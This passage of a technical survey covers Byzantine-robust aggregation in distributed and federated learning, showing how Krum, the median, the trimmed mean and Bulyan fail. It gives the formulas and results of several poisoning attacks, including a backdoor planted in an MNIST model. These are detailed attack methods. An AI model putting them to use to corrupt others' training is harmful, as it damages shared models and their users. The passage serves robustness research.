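Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had already obtained a similar guarantee for the geometric median. They also assume a strongly convex loss and data drawn independently from one distribution, and the server has to know f. The server divides the n messages into k groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages.

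The grouping recovers some of the averaging that a plain median gives up, but one corrupted worker can corrupt its whole group's average. To keep most groups free of corrupted workers, the server needs more than 2f groups, where f is the number of corrupted workers. With 100 workers, 5 of them corrupted, 11 groups of about nine are enough, because at most 5 groups can contain a corrupted worker. With only 5 groups of twenty, 3 corrupted workers in different groups would control a majority of the averages.

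Chen and colleagues prove that the method tolerates any f slightly below n/2. After a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the total number of examples N, the distance to the best model is of order

max{ √(df/N), √(d/N) }.

The √f factor arises because the number of groups has to grow with f, so each average covers about N/(2f) examples and is noisier. The set of corrupted workers may change from round to round, which the geometric median can handle because it is computed without any record of which worker sent what.

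Since N = ns, the attack term, ignoring d, is √δ/√s, compared with δ/√s for the trimmed mean. At 1% corruption, the first is ten times as large as the second. Chen and colleagues suspected that the √f was not fundamental, and the 2018 rates confirmed this under Yin and colleagues' assumptions. The improvement depends on honest messages being close to normal. When the server knows only that the noise has finite variance, √δ is the best possible, as the statistical results above showed.

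### Measuring the noise in real training

Checking whether Krum's precondition holds in practice requires measuring σ/‖g‖, which papers call the variance-to-norm ratio although σ is a standard deviation. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) estimated this ratio over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier, for batch sizes up to 256. They compared it with the limits for two rules, with 1 and with 5 corrupted workers.

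One rule was Multi-Krum. The other was minimum-diameter averaging, which goes through every subset of n − f messages, finds the subset whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. Blanchard and colleagues had considered a rule of this kind and rejected it for its cost. With 18 workers and 5 corrupted there are 8568 subsets to check, and with 100 workers and 20 corrupted more than 10²⁰. In return the rule tolerates much more noise, because its condition is only that σ/‖g‖ stays below (n − f)/(2f). For 18 workers, the two formulas give these limits:

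| Rule | Largest allowed σ/‖g‖, f = 1 | Largest allowed σ/‖g‖, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 8.5 | 1.3 |

Multi-Krum did not meet its condition at any batch size, including 256. Minimum-diameter averaging met its condition at ordinary batch sizes with one corrupted worker, but with five it did not, even at a batch size of 256.

At a batch of 256, the honest noise was more than 1.3 times as long as the gradient. Reducing that ratio to 0.083 would take a batch about 240 times as large, or some 60,000 examples in each worker's message. Under the sharper 2023 analysis of Krum, the ratio must be below 0.33, which would still take about 3,900 examples. These are lower estimates, since the true ratio may have been well above 1.3. The measurements come from a small academic model and cover only the start of training, when the gradient is usually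 long.

Accuracy fell when the condition failed. El Mhamdi and colleagues ran minimum-diameter averaging with 20 workers, 8 of them corrupted. The corrupted workers shifted their messages slightly in each coordinate to blend in with the honest ones. This reduced accuracy to around 40%, from 67% without an attack. The damage became clear once more than a fifth of the workers were corrupted, and larger batches reduced the damage.

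El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to lower the ratio without larger batches by having each worker send a running average of its gradients. They tested this on six robust rules in 736 training configurations. Where an attack had done serious damage, the averaging always raised the best accuracy, and in more than 60% of those cases it won back at least 20%.

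## The 2019 attack that stays within the honest spread

Krum's theorem gives no protection once honest noise is large compared with the gradient, and a simple attack showed the harm this could allow. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had every corrupted worker send the same vector, which differed slightly from the honest mean in every coordinate. Earlier defences looked for messages far from the rest, on the assumption that an attacker has to make large changes to do harm.

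### How the corrupted workers choose their message

The corrupted workers first compute their own gradients honestly. From these f vectors they calculate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each coordinate j. Then they all send

μⱼ + z · σⱼ, for every coordinate j.

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise in coordinate j. Over all coordinates the shift has length zσ, where σ² is the total variance as before. All workers draw their data from the same source, so the corrupted workers' own gradients are a fair sample of everyone's. The attacker therefore does not need to see any honest messages, although the standard threat model would allow it to.

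To choose z, Baruch and colleagues consider the median of one coordinate. The f corrupted values all sit at the same point. If enough honest values lie beyond that point to form a majority together with the corrupted ones, the median is the corrupted value. The number of honest workers needed is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.

Assuming that honest values are normally distributed, the attacker takes the largest z that satisfies

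Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupted, so s = 2. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This calculation contains a mistake. Only the 26 honest workers can lie beyond the corrupted ones, so the right fraction is 24/26 = 0.923, and z is about 1.43. At 1.75σⱼ, on average only one of the 26 honest workers lies further out, and the chance that at least two do is about 28%. At 1.43σⱼ, the average is two and the chance is about 60%. The attack is only slightly weaker when fewer than two honest workers lie further out. Even if none do, the median is the average of the two highest honest values, which is still far above the honest mean.

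The published version appears to use the corrected fraction. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, wrote the condition with (n − f − s)/(n − f). *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) use the same fraction.

The formula allows a large z only when almost half the workers are corrupted. With 12 corrupted out of 51, the corrected version gives z = 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 and z = 1.5 in their main experiments, so they did not follow their own limit. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the formula's value was ineffective in its tests and uses a z picked by trial instead.

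### Why trimming, Krum and Bulyan let the message through

The paper's main experiment has 51 workers, 10 of them corrupted, and z = 1. If honest values are normally distributed, six or seven of the 41 honest workers lie more than one standard deviation above the mean in any given coordinate, so their values there are more extreme than the corrupted ones.

The trimmed mean drops the ten largest values, which are those six or seven honest ones and only three or four corrupted ones. The other corrupted values stay in the average. It also drops the ten smallest values, all honest, which raises the result further. The output is about 0.30σⱼ too high. Baruch and colleagues tested a variant that averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median, here 31. The corrupted values pull the median up to 0.31σⱼ, so all ten are usually among the nearest 31, and the output is about 0.50σⱼ too high.

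Krum compares whole vectors. Two honest messages lie at a squared distance of about 2σ² from each other. With z = 1, a corrupted message is as far from the honest mean as a typical honest message is, so its squared distance to an honest message is also about 2σ². But the corrupted messages are identical, so the distances between them are zero. Each score adds up the 39 nearest neighbours:

- an honest message scores about 39 × 2σ² = 78σ²
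- a corrupted message scores about 9 × 0 + 30 × 2σ² = 60σ²

The server picks a corrupted message. When z is below 1, a single corrupted worker may be enough to cause this, because its message is then closer to the honest messages than they are to one another.

An honest message would have been just as far from the honest mean, so a bound on distance does not distinguish the two outcomes. But the error from corrupted messages points the same way every round, so it adds up. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) later built the *PoisonedFL* attack around this consistency.

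Bulyan combines the two approaches. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed it in 2018 because an attacker could hide one huge coordinate in a vector that Krum might still select. The server runs Krum repeatedly to collect n − 2f messages, then averages the n − 4f values nearest the median in each coordinate. The rule requires n ≥ 4f + 3. In the example, it collects 31 messages. If all ten corrupted messages are among them, the corrupted share rises from about a fifth to about a third. The last step then averages only 11 values, and the output is about 0.83σⱼ too high.

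The plain mean moves by only 10/51, or about 0.20σⱼ, because 41 honest workers dilute the shift.

### What the attack did to an image classifier

Baruch and colleagues trained a small network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table below shows the losses they reported with 20% of the workers corrupted and z = 1, as a share of that accuracy. The first column of figures is the idealised shift calculated above, and the last is the remaining accuracy, calculated from the losses.

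| Rule | Calculated shift | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.20σⱼ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (nearest to the median) | 0.50σⱼ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.83σⱼ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.00σⱼ | 66% | 20% |

Larger shifts went with larger losses of accuracy. In a separate test without any defence, Baruch and colleagues had every worker add the same number of standard deviations to its message. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation, and to 20.9% with a full one. Krum's accuracy of 20% is close to the 20.9%, as one would expect if the server picked a corrupted message in nearly every round. Krum was also the most sensitive to small numbers of attackers, losing 33% of its accuracy with only 5% of the workers corrupted.

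Plain averaging also did best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 24% of the workers corrupted and z = 1.5, the mean shifted by 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36σⱼ, which had only a minor effect on accuracy. The mean is still unsafe because one corrupted worker can control it. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know whether the server uses the mean or a robust rule can prepare for both by using one corrupted worker against the mean and the rest for the small shift.

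Corrupted workers can also use the same range to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They train a model with the backdoor and clip each of its parameters to within zσⱼ of the mean. Under all three robust rules, with 24% of workers corrupted and z only 0.2, the MNIST model learned to label nearly every image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. Its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than one percentage point. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 37% of images with the square.

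Two of the NeurIPS reviewers questioned how to interpret the results. One asked whether the paper showed only that defences fail outside their own assumptions, and wanted a fuller analysis of the case where honest variance is too high. The meta-reviewer asked for a clearer threat model, since the attacked rules might still be robust in their original setting. This is a fair point, because the attack contradicts neither Krum's theorem nor the error rates for the trimmed mean. According to the abstract of the published version by Baruch and colleagues, the attack works if the variance between workers is high enough, and even MNIST meets this condition.

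### Attacks that search for the largest shift

The formula for z relies on a normal distribution and uses the same z throughout training. Later attackers dropped both restrictions and searched in each round for the largest shift that a rule would accept.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked federated learning, where each worker trains on its own private data and sends back an updated model. Let x be the new model that the server would compute without an attack, and x′ the one it computes under attack. Let q be the list of directions in which the parameters would move without an attack, with +1 for each that would rise and −1 for each that would fall. The attacker maximises

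⟨q, x − x′⟩,

which means pushing every parameter as far as possible against the way it was going to move. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the distance between x and x′ regardless of direction, and this was much less effective against the trimmed mean and the median.

Against Krum, one corrupted worker sends x₀ − λq, where x₀ is the model it received at the start of the round. The attacker wants the largest λ for which Krum still selects this message, so it starts from a proved upper limit and halves λ until Krum selects the message. The other corrupted workers send nearly identical vectors so that the message has close neighbours.

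The attack on the trimmed mean and the median needs no search. If a parameter would fall without the attack, the corrupted workers send values above the largest honest one, and if it would rise, they send values below the smallest. Fang and colleagues show that this is the best possible attack for their objective. With 20 of 100 workers corrupted, the trimmed mean discards all 20 corrupted values at one end and 20 honest values at the other. It returns the average of the remaining 60 honest values, which is biased by 0.42σⱼ for normal data.

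An attacker who sees only the corrupted workers' own models has to guess the honest extremes. In this version Fang and colleagues do go back to the normal distribution, and send values between three and four standard deviations from the mean. They trained a neural network on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, and measured the share of test images it got wrong:

| Rule | No attack | Random values | Attacker sees own workers | Attacker sees all workers |
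|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

In the "random values" column, the corrupted workers drew each parameter from a normal distribution fitted to the workers' models before the attack. These messages also blended in but did almost no harm, because their errors had no consistent direction. Fang and colleagues note that the proven error rates for the trimmed mean and the median still hold under their attack. Those rates leave out constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice.

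*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed two attacks that require no knowledge of the server's rule. The corrupted workers all send m = v̄ + γp, where v̄ is the honest mean and p is a fixed harmful direction, and they look for the largest γ that satisfies a constraint on distances. In the formulas below, vᵢ and vⱼ are honest messages.

- Min-Max: maxᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖
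- Min-Sum: Σᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

Under Min-Max, the corrupted message is no further from any honest message than the two most distant honest messages are from each other. Under Min-Sum, its total squared distance to the honest messages is no larger than the largest such total for any honest message. This total depends only on a point's distance to the honest mean and increases with it, so the Min-Sum constraint is equivalent to the corrupted message being no further from the honest mean than the furthest honest message is.

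Min-Sum allows a much bigger shift than the formula of Baruch and colleagues. In a model with many parameters, most honest messages lie about σ from their mean, so Min-Sum allows a shift of at least σ. For 50 workers with 10 corrupted, the formula gives z = 0.25, or 0.47 in its uncorrected version.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks in this setting on CIFAR-10 with the AlexNet network. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker sees the honest messages but does not know the aggregation rule.

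| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

For CIFAR-10 they used the standard deviations of the coordinates as the direction p, as Baruch and colleagues had done, so the gain came mainly from a larger γ. They attribute the difference between their two attacks to distance from the honest mean. Min-Sum messages stay closer to it and more often pass the selection in Krum and Bulyan, while Min-Max generally allows a larger push, which does more damage when the server averages several messages. Attackers who saw only their own workers' data did almost as well in many cases. Against the trimmed mean, Min-Max still lowered accuracy by 38.7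 points.

The older attack sometimes fails. On a dataset of shopping records, it raised Krum's accuracy by about 16 points, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to a shift so small that it acted like helpful noise.

These attacks remain standard tests. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tested them against older rules and newer defences, with 20% of workers corrupted, and found that the attack of Baruch and colleagues was ineffective in most cases once the server used a defence. Against the trimmed mean on MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for Min-Max and 21.3 for the attack of Fang and colleagues. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that it is unrealistic in large deployments to assume that attackers corrupt 20% or more of the participants, or that they see honest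 messages before sending their own.

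## The 2019 attack on the direction of the expected output

The corrupted workers in the attack of Baruch and colleagues shift every coordinate by a fixed number of standard deviations, whichever way the gradient points. Xie and colleagues published an attack in the same year that aims at the gradient itself. In *inner-product manipulation*, the corrupted workers choose messages that make ⟨g, E[A]⟩ negative, so that the model moves uphill on average. In the usual version, every corrupted worker sends

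−ε · v̄,

where v̄ is the honest mean and ε is a positive number. Large values of ε defeat the coordinate-wise median, and small ones defeat Krum.

### Distance and direction

A year earlier, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, had defined robustness by distance alone. Their definition requires

E‖A − g‖² ≤ Δ,

where Δ depends on the honest noise and on n and f. It sets no minimum length for the gradient, so it applies at every stage of training. They also proved that with a small enough constant learning rate γ, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is in expectation at most

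2(F(x₀) − F(x*))/(γT) + Δ,

where x₀ is the starting model and x* the best one. The first term fades as training goes on, but Δ stays. The theorem therefore allows training to stall anywhere the gradient is shorter than √Δ.

With 25 workers, 12 of them corrupted, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle value in each coordinate, so it is the same as the median. The 2018 bound is then Δ = 338σ², so training may stall far from the optimum, while the gradient is still 18 times as long as the typical error of one honest message.

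Xie and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that a bound on the distance between a rule's output and the gradient does not guarantee the output's direction when the gradient is shorter than the bound. They do not dispute the theorems that prove such bounds, but they therefore judge a rule by the direction condition, ⟨g, E[A]⟩ ≥ 0 for every attack.

The angle condition of 2017 is stronger because it requires a strictly positive inner product, but the proofs for Krum and later rules hold only when honest noise is low. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) gives the general form of this variance-to-norm condition, which requires σ to be smaller than ‖g‖ times a constant that depends on the rule, n and f. The 2019 theorems describe cases where the condition fails and an attacker can reverse the expected output.

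### Reversing the median

Five workers train a model with one parameter. The three honest ones send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the two corrupted ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five messages is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest mean. Any two numbers below −0.1 would have had the same effect. The median is an honest message, and it is as far from the honest mean as 0.3 is.

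The general theorem covers the largest minority that the median tolerates, n − 2f = 1. All honest messages have the same mean g, and the noise in coordinate j has a standard deviation of at least σⱼ. If

|gⱼ| < σⱼ/√(n − f − 1) for every coordinate j,

then some attack makes ⟨g, E[A]⟩ negative.

The median treats each coordinate separately, so it is enough to prove the result for one. Suppose gⱼ is positive. The f corrupted workers all send values below the smallest honest one. The median is the (f + 1)th of the 2f + 1 values in increasing order, which is the smallest honest value. According to the proof, this value is on average at least σⱼ/√(n − f − 1) below gⱼ, so its average is negative. If gⱼ is negative, the corrupted workers send values above the largest honest one.

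The same counting works for any number of corrupted workers. If n is odd and k corrupted values lie below all the honest ones while the other f − k lie above, the median is the honest value at position (n + 1)/2 − k, counted from the bottom. The corrupted workers can therefore select which honest value the server uses by choosing k.

### A gap in the proof, and the numbers for normal noise

The claim about the smallest honest value rests on an inequality that Hawkins proved in 1971. *How Deviant Can You Be?* (Goroncy and Rychlik, 2006) states it for a fixed list of m numbers. The smallest number lies at least s/√(m − 1) below their average, where s is the standard deviation of those m numbers. The 2019 proof replaces s with the standard deviation of the underlying distribution, which is not always valid.

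Suppose each honest message is 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.218. With 13 honest workers and 12 corrupted ones, the theorem's limit is 0.218/√12 = 0.063, which is above the mean, so its condition holds. But the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so no attack can make it negative. The theorem as printed is therefore false for such lopsided noise. Using the average value of s instead of σⱼ fixes the proof.

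For normal noise, the median shifts much further than the theorem guarantees. *Numerical Computation of Low Moments of Order Statistics from a Normal Population* (Rosser, 1951) tabulates the average position of each value in a sorted normal sample. The smallest of 13 values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single parameter. With 25 workers, 12 of them corrupted, the median's expected output is therefore g − 1.67σ. The theorem guarantees a shift of at least σ/√12 = 0.29σ, about a sixth of that.

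The attacker can reverse the expected output whenever the gradient is shorter than the shift. The table lists the shift for 25 workers and smaller numbers of corrupted ones, next to the worst-case bias curve's value for unlimited workers.

| Corrupted workers out of 25 | Honest value that the median returns | Expected shift | Shift with unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8th smallest of 20 | 0.31σ | 0.32σ |
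| 8 | 5th smallest of 17 | 0.62σ | 0.63σ |
| 10 | 3rd smallest of 15 | 0.95σ | 0.97σ |
| 12 | smallest of 13 | 1.67σ | 1.77σ |

With 12 corrupted workers and a gradient of length σ, the expected output is −0.67σ, and the output has the wrong sign in 89% of rounds. With 5 corrupted workers and the same gradient, the expected output still has the correct sign, at +0.69σ.

These outputs are well within the 2018 distance bound. When the median returns the smallest of 13 honest values, its average squared error is about 3.1σ², less than 1% of the 338σ² that the bound allows.

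For the median, there is a gap between the gradient sizes at which the attack works and those covered by a proven guarantee. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proves the angle condition when ‖g‖ exceeds √(n − f) · σ, which is 3.6σ for 25 workers with 12 corrupted. For one parameter with normal noise, the attack works when ‖g‖ is below 1.67σ. With 5 corrupted workers, the attack works only below 0.31σ, yet the guarantee requires more than 4.5σ because the factor √(n − f) grows with the number of honest workers. Most of the gap therefore comes from a loose proof.

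The calculation so far assumes that the corrupted workers know the sign of the true gradient. An attacker who sends −ε · v̄ uses the sign of the honest mean instead, and when the gradient is short, noise can give that mean the wrong sign. For normal noise, 13 honest workers and an ε large enough to put the corrupted values outside the honest range, the expected output is

g − 1.67σ · (2Φ(√13 · g/σ) − 1).

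At g = 0.1σ this is −0.37σ, compared with −1.57σ for an attacker who knows the sign. It stays negative for every gradient between 0 and 1.67σ. For very small gradients it is about −3.8g, so the model moves uphill almost four times as fast as honest workers would move it downhill.

### Reversing Krum

Krum ignores distant messages, so a large −ε · v̄ does not work against it. The corrupted workers instead need to send identical messages close to the honest ones, as in the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

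In a second example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three corrupted workers all send −0.1. With nine workers, each Krum score adds up the squared distances to the four nearest messages:

- a corrupted message scores 0 + 0 + 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244
- the honest message 0 scores 0.02² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.0304
- every other honest message scores more.

Krum returns −0.1, the opposite sign to the honest mean.

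The theorem again takes the largest number of corrupted workers that the rule tolerates, here n − 2f = 3. It has three conditions:

- Every honest message lies within ‖v̄‖ of v̄.
- Any two honest messages are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart.
- The number of honest workers, n − f, is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then returns −ε · v̄, and the expected output is −ε · g.

The proof compares the scores of corrupted and honest messages. Each score sums the squared distances to a message's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. A corrupted message has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only two of its counted neighbours are honest. Each of those is at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ away, so the corrupted score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖². Every neighbour of an honest message, honest or corrupted, is at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so the honest score is at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖v̄‖². With enough honest workers, this exceeds the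 corrupted score.

The third condition requires more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1, more than 52 for ε = 0.5, and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. Since n − 2f = 3, the total for ε = 0.1 is at least 1767 workers, of which 882 are corrupted.

The conditions also conflict in small models. The honest messages must all fit inside a ball of radius ‖v̄‖ and be at least ε‖v̄‖ apart. In a model with d parameters, at most (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ messages can meet both requirements. With one or two parameters, this is fewer than the third condition requires, so the theorem does not apply to models that small.

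Large models can satisfy the theorem's conditions. When noise is spread over many coordinates, an honest message is about σ from the honest mean and about 1.4σ from any other honest message. The theorem then applies if the noise is between 0.7ε and about 1 times as long as the gradient. For ε = 0.5, σ must be between roughly 0.35‖g‖ and ‖g‖. El Mhamdi and colleagues found noise more than 1.3 times as long as the gradient at a batch size of 256, which is above this range.

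More noise makes the attack easier, though, and the theorem excludes it only because of how the proof works. The nine-worker example breaks all three conditions and Krum still fails. A rough calculation for a large model gives a more useful threshold. With 25 workers, 11 of them corrupted, each score uses 12 neighbours. A corrupted message has ten at distance zero and two honest ones, at a squared distance of about σ² + (1 + ε)²‖v̄‖² each. An honest message with 12 honest neighbours scores about 12 × 2σ² = 24σ². The corrupted message wins if

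(1 + ε) · ‖v̄‖ < 3.3σ.

This holds whenever the honest mean is shorter than 3.0σ for ε = 0.1, 1.7σ for ε = 1, or 0.30σ for ε = 10. The noise left after averaging 14 honest messages already gives v̄ a length of about 0.27σ, so ε = 10 works only when the gradient is almost zero. At these numbers, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee the direction of Krum's output only for gradients longer than 59σ, so neither result applies to gradients between about 3σ and 59σ.

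The plain mean does better than Krum against this message. When 11 of 25 workers send −0.1 · v̄, Krum returns −0.1 · v̄, while the mean is 0.52 · v̄, which points the right way at about half the normal size.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They used 25 workers with a batch of 50 images each, and repeated each run ten times. After some epochs of normal training, they replaced a random set of honest messages with corrupted ones in every round, 12 for the median and 11 for Krum.

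| Value of ε | Median, 12 corrupted | Krum, 11 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | fails | holds |
| 1 | not tested | fails |
| 0.5 | not tested | fails |
| 0.1 | fails | fails |
| 0 | stops improving | not tested |
| −10 | holds | not tested |

The Krum results fit the rough threshold above, since a large ε puts the corrupted messages too far from the honest ones for Krum to select them. The median withstands the attack at ε = −10 because the corrupted values then lie on the same side of zero as the honest mean and push the output in that direction.

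At ε = 0 the corrupted workers send zeros. With 12 zeros and 13 honest values in a coordinate, the median is exactly zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. They almost never all have the same sign when noise is large compared with the gradient, so most parameters stop changing. Xie and colleagues suggest a different cause, that small values of ε increase the variance of training.

The experiment covers only the extreme case for each rule, with 48% and 44% of workers corrupted. For the median, the order-statistic table suggests that with 20% corrupted, the attack still reverses the expected output, but only when the gradient is less than about a third of the noise in one message.

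Earlier tests had missed the weakness, although some used similar attacks. Yin and colleagues flipped the labels of training images, which probably scattered the corrupted values on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues sent a vector opposite to the gradient but made it so long that Krum discarded it. In 2018 Xie and colleagues had themselves multiplied the negative sum of the honest messages by 10²⁰. With 6 of 20 workers corrupted, the trimmed mean ended at a bad solution, but Krum could discard such long messages and only converged more slowly.

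Researchers now tune that length automatically. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), the corrupted workers send (1 − τ) · v̄, where τ = 1 + ε, and a line search finds τ. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) runs a new search in each round for the attack strength that moves the output furthest from the honest mean. Because this search maximises distance, it may not find the message that does most to reverse the output's direction.

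The two kinds of 2019 attack also behave differently as corruption grows. *SWB-DM* (2026) measured the distance between a new rule's output and the honest mean with 0 to 4 corrupted workers out of 10. Under inner-product manipulation, this error rose at every step, from 1.48 to 3.68. Under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, it first fell from 1.48 to 1.09 with two corrupted workers, then rose. The new rule's error was larger than the median's at every level of corruption under both attacks, yet it trained better models, so a smaller error in each round did not mean better training. The full method also stores past updates, so the comparison does not test the rule alone.

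### What the direction condition leaves out

The direction condition doesn't require any minimum speed. In the CIFAR-10 run with ε = 0, symmetric noise would make the median's expected output point slightly in the right direction in each coordinate, because 13 honest values are more likely to share the gradient's sign than the opposite one. The median would then satisfy the condition against this attack, even though training still stops.

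A proof of convergence needs more than the 2017 angle condition. In *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Roberts and Smyth (2022) also assume that the average squared length of the output is at most a constant times that of an honest message. With learning rates that shrink in proportion to k⁻ᵖ in round k, for p between ½ and 1, they prove that the gradient's expected length falls towards zero at a rate of 1/K^((1−p)/2) after K rounds. Even with p close to ½, halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

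Their theorem caps the learning rate at a multiple of 1 − sin α. A rule that only just meets the direction condition has no positive margin, so the cap is zero and the theorem covers no positive learning rate. Their proof does not explicitly assume anything about the ratio of noise to gradient, but they note that rules such as Krum and the geometric median need a similar assumption to meet the angle condition.

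The direction condition also concerns only the average, so individual steps can do harm even when the average is correct. Suppose 12 of 25 workers toss a shared coin in each round, and all send very high values on heads and very low ones on tails. The median is then the largest or the smallest of the 13 honest values. For normal noise the two shifts cancel, and the expected output is exactly g. But the output's average squared error is 3.1σ², forty times that of the mean of the honest values. With a gradient of 0.1σ, about half of all steps go the wrong way. On the loss F(x) = ½x², with a small constant learning rate, the model ends up fluctuating around the optimum at an average squared distance forty times as large as without the attack. Shrinking the learning rate averages these errors away but slows training.

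Xie and colleagues hoped that researchers would design new defences to satisfy their condition. When the gradient is small, Huber's argument about two indistinguishable mixtures shows that no useful defence can do this using only the current messages. With normal noise and a single parameter, an attacker can make any rule's expected output the same for a gradient of +g as for −g, as long as g is no larger than the median's worst-case bias. That output satisfies the direction condition in both cases only if it is zero.

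## Definitions that scale the allowed error with honest variance, 2021–2026

When the gradient is small compared with the noise, no useful rule can meet the direction condition from one round of messages. From 2021 onwards, researchers instead required the output's distance from the honest mean to be small in proportion to the spread of the honest messages, which rules can achieve. The 2018 *Phocas* definition had already tied the allowed error to the noise, though with factors as large as 338. The newer definitions also require the allowed error to shrink as the corrupted fraction falls. They were a response to the finding that several supposedly robust rules can fail even when every worker is honest.

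### Median-like rules can fail without an attacker

In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues gave examples in which no workers are corrupted and all the data come from the same source. In the simplest, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true gradient is zero. The average of 1001 such messages is typically within about 0.03 of zero. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so their error is 1 however many workers there are.

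Those errors at least cancel out over many rounds. Lopsided noise causes an error that always points the same way. Suppose the messages have the density

p(x) = 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1.

The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.75, but the median is 1.26. This gap of 0.28σ is about what an attacker with 18% of the workers could cause if the noise were normal, and adding workers does not reduce the gap. It can also reverse a training step. If we subtract 1.4 from every message, the true gradient is 0.1 and the median is about −0.14, so the model moves uphill even without an attacker. The error rate that Yin and colleagues proved for the median does not cover this case, because the density has infinite skewness.

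Karimireddy and colleagues found the same weakness in training. They used MNIST digits, with each class half as common as the one before in both the training and test images. Sixteen honest workers each computed a gradient from a single image per round. The two most common classes made up 75% of the images, so most gradients in a typical round came from those classes and resembled one another. The median, the geometric median and Krum ignored the rare gradients, so models trained with them learned only the two common digits and got stuck at 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean didn't have this limit because it still makes some use of the rare gradients.

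The 2021 paper also proves that on some simple convex problems, ordinary averaging converges to the optimum but these three rules never do, however many workers there are. Larger batches help when all workers draw from the same data, and Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the median and Krum may then be good enough for standard image recognition.

Larger batches do not help when the workers' data differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained on an imbalanced MNIST with 20 honest workers. When the workers drew from the same mixture of digits, every aggregation rule reached about 98% or 99% accuracy. When each worker held different digits, the plain average still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%.

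### An error proportional to δ and to the spread

Karimireddy and colleagues responded in 2021 with a definition that has two numbers, δmax for the largest corrupted fraction that a rule tolerates and c for the quality of its output. Let ρ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between any two honest messages. When the messages come independently from one source, ρ² = 2σ². A rule A is a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator if, for every δ up to δmax,

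E‖A − v̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²,

where v̄ is the honest mean and the average runs over the honest noise and any randomness in the rule itself.

If no worker is corrupted, the allowed error is zero, so the rule must return the exact mean. The median and Krum don't do this in the ±1 example, so they don't satisfy the definition. The rule must also return the exact mean of the honest messages when those messages are all identical, which is easy if they form a majority.

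No rule that must handle every kind of noise can improve on this proportionality to δ. Suppose there are 1000 workers, up to 4% of them may be corrupted, and ρ = 1. Each honest worker sends 5 with probability 2% and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.1. The server receives about 20 fives and 980 zeros. It would receive the same list if the honest workers always sent 0 and 20 corrupted workers sent 5, but then the true mean would be 0. Whatever the server returns, it misses one of the two means by at least 0.05.

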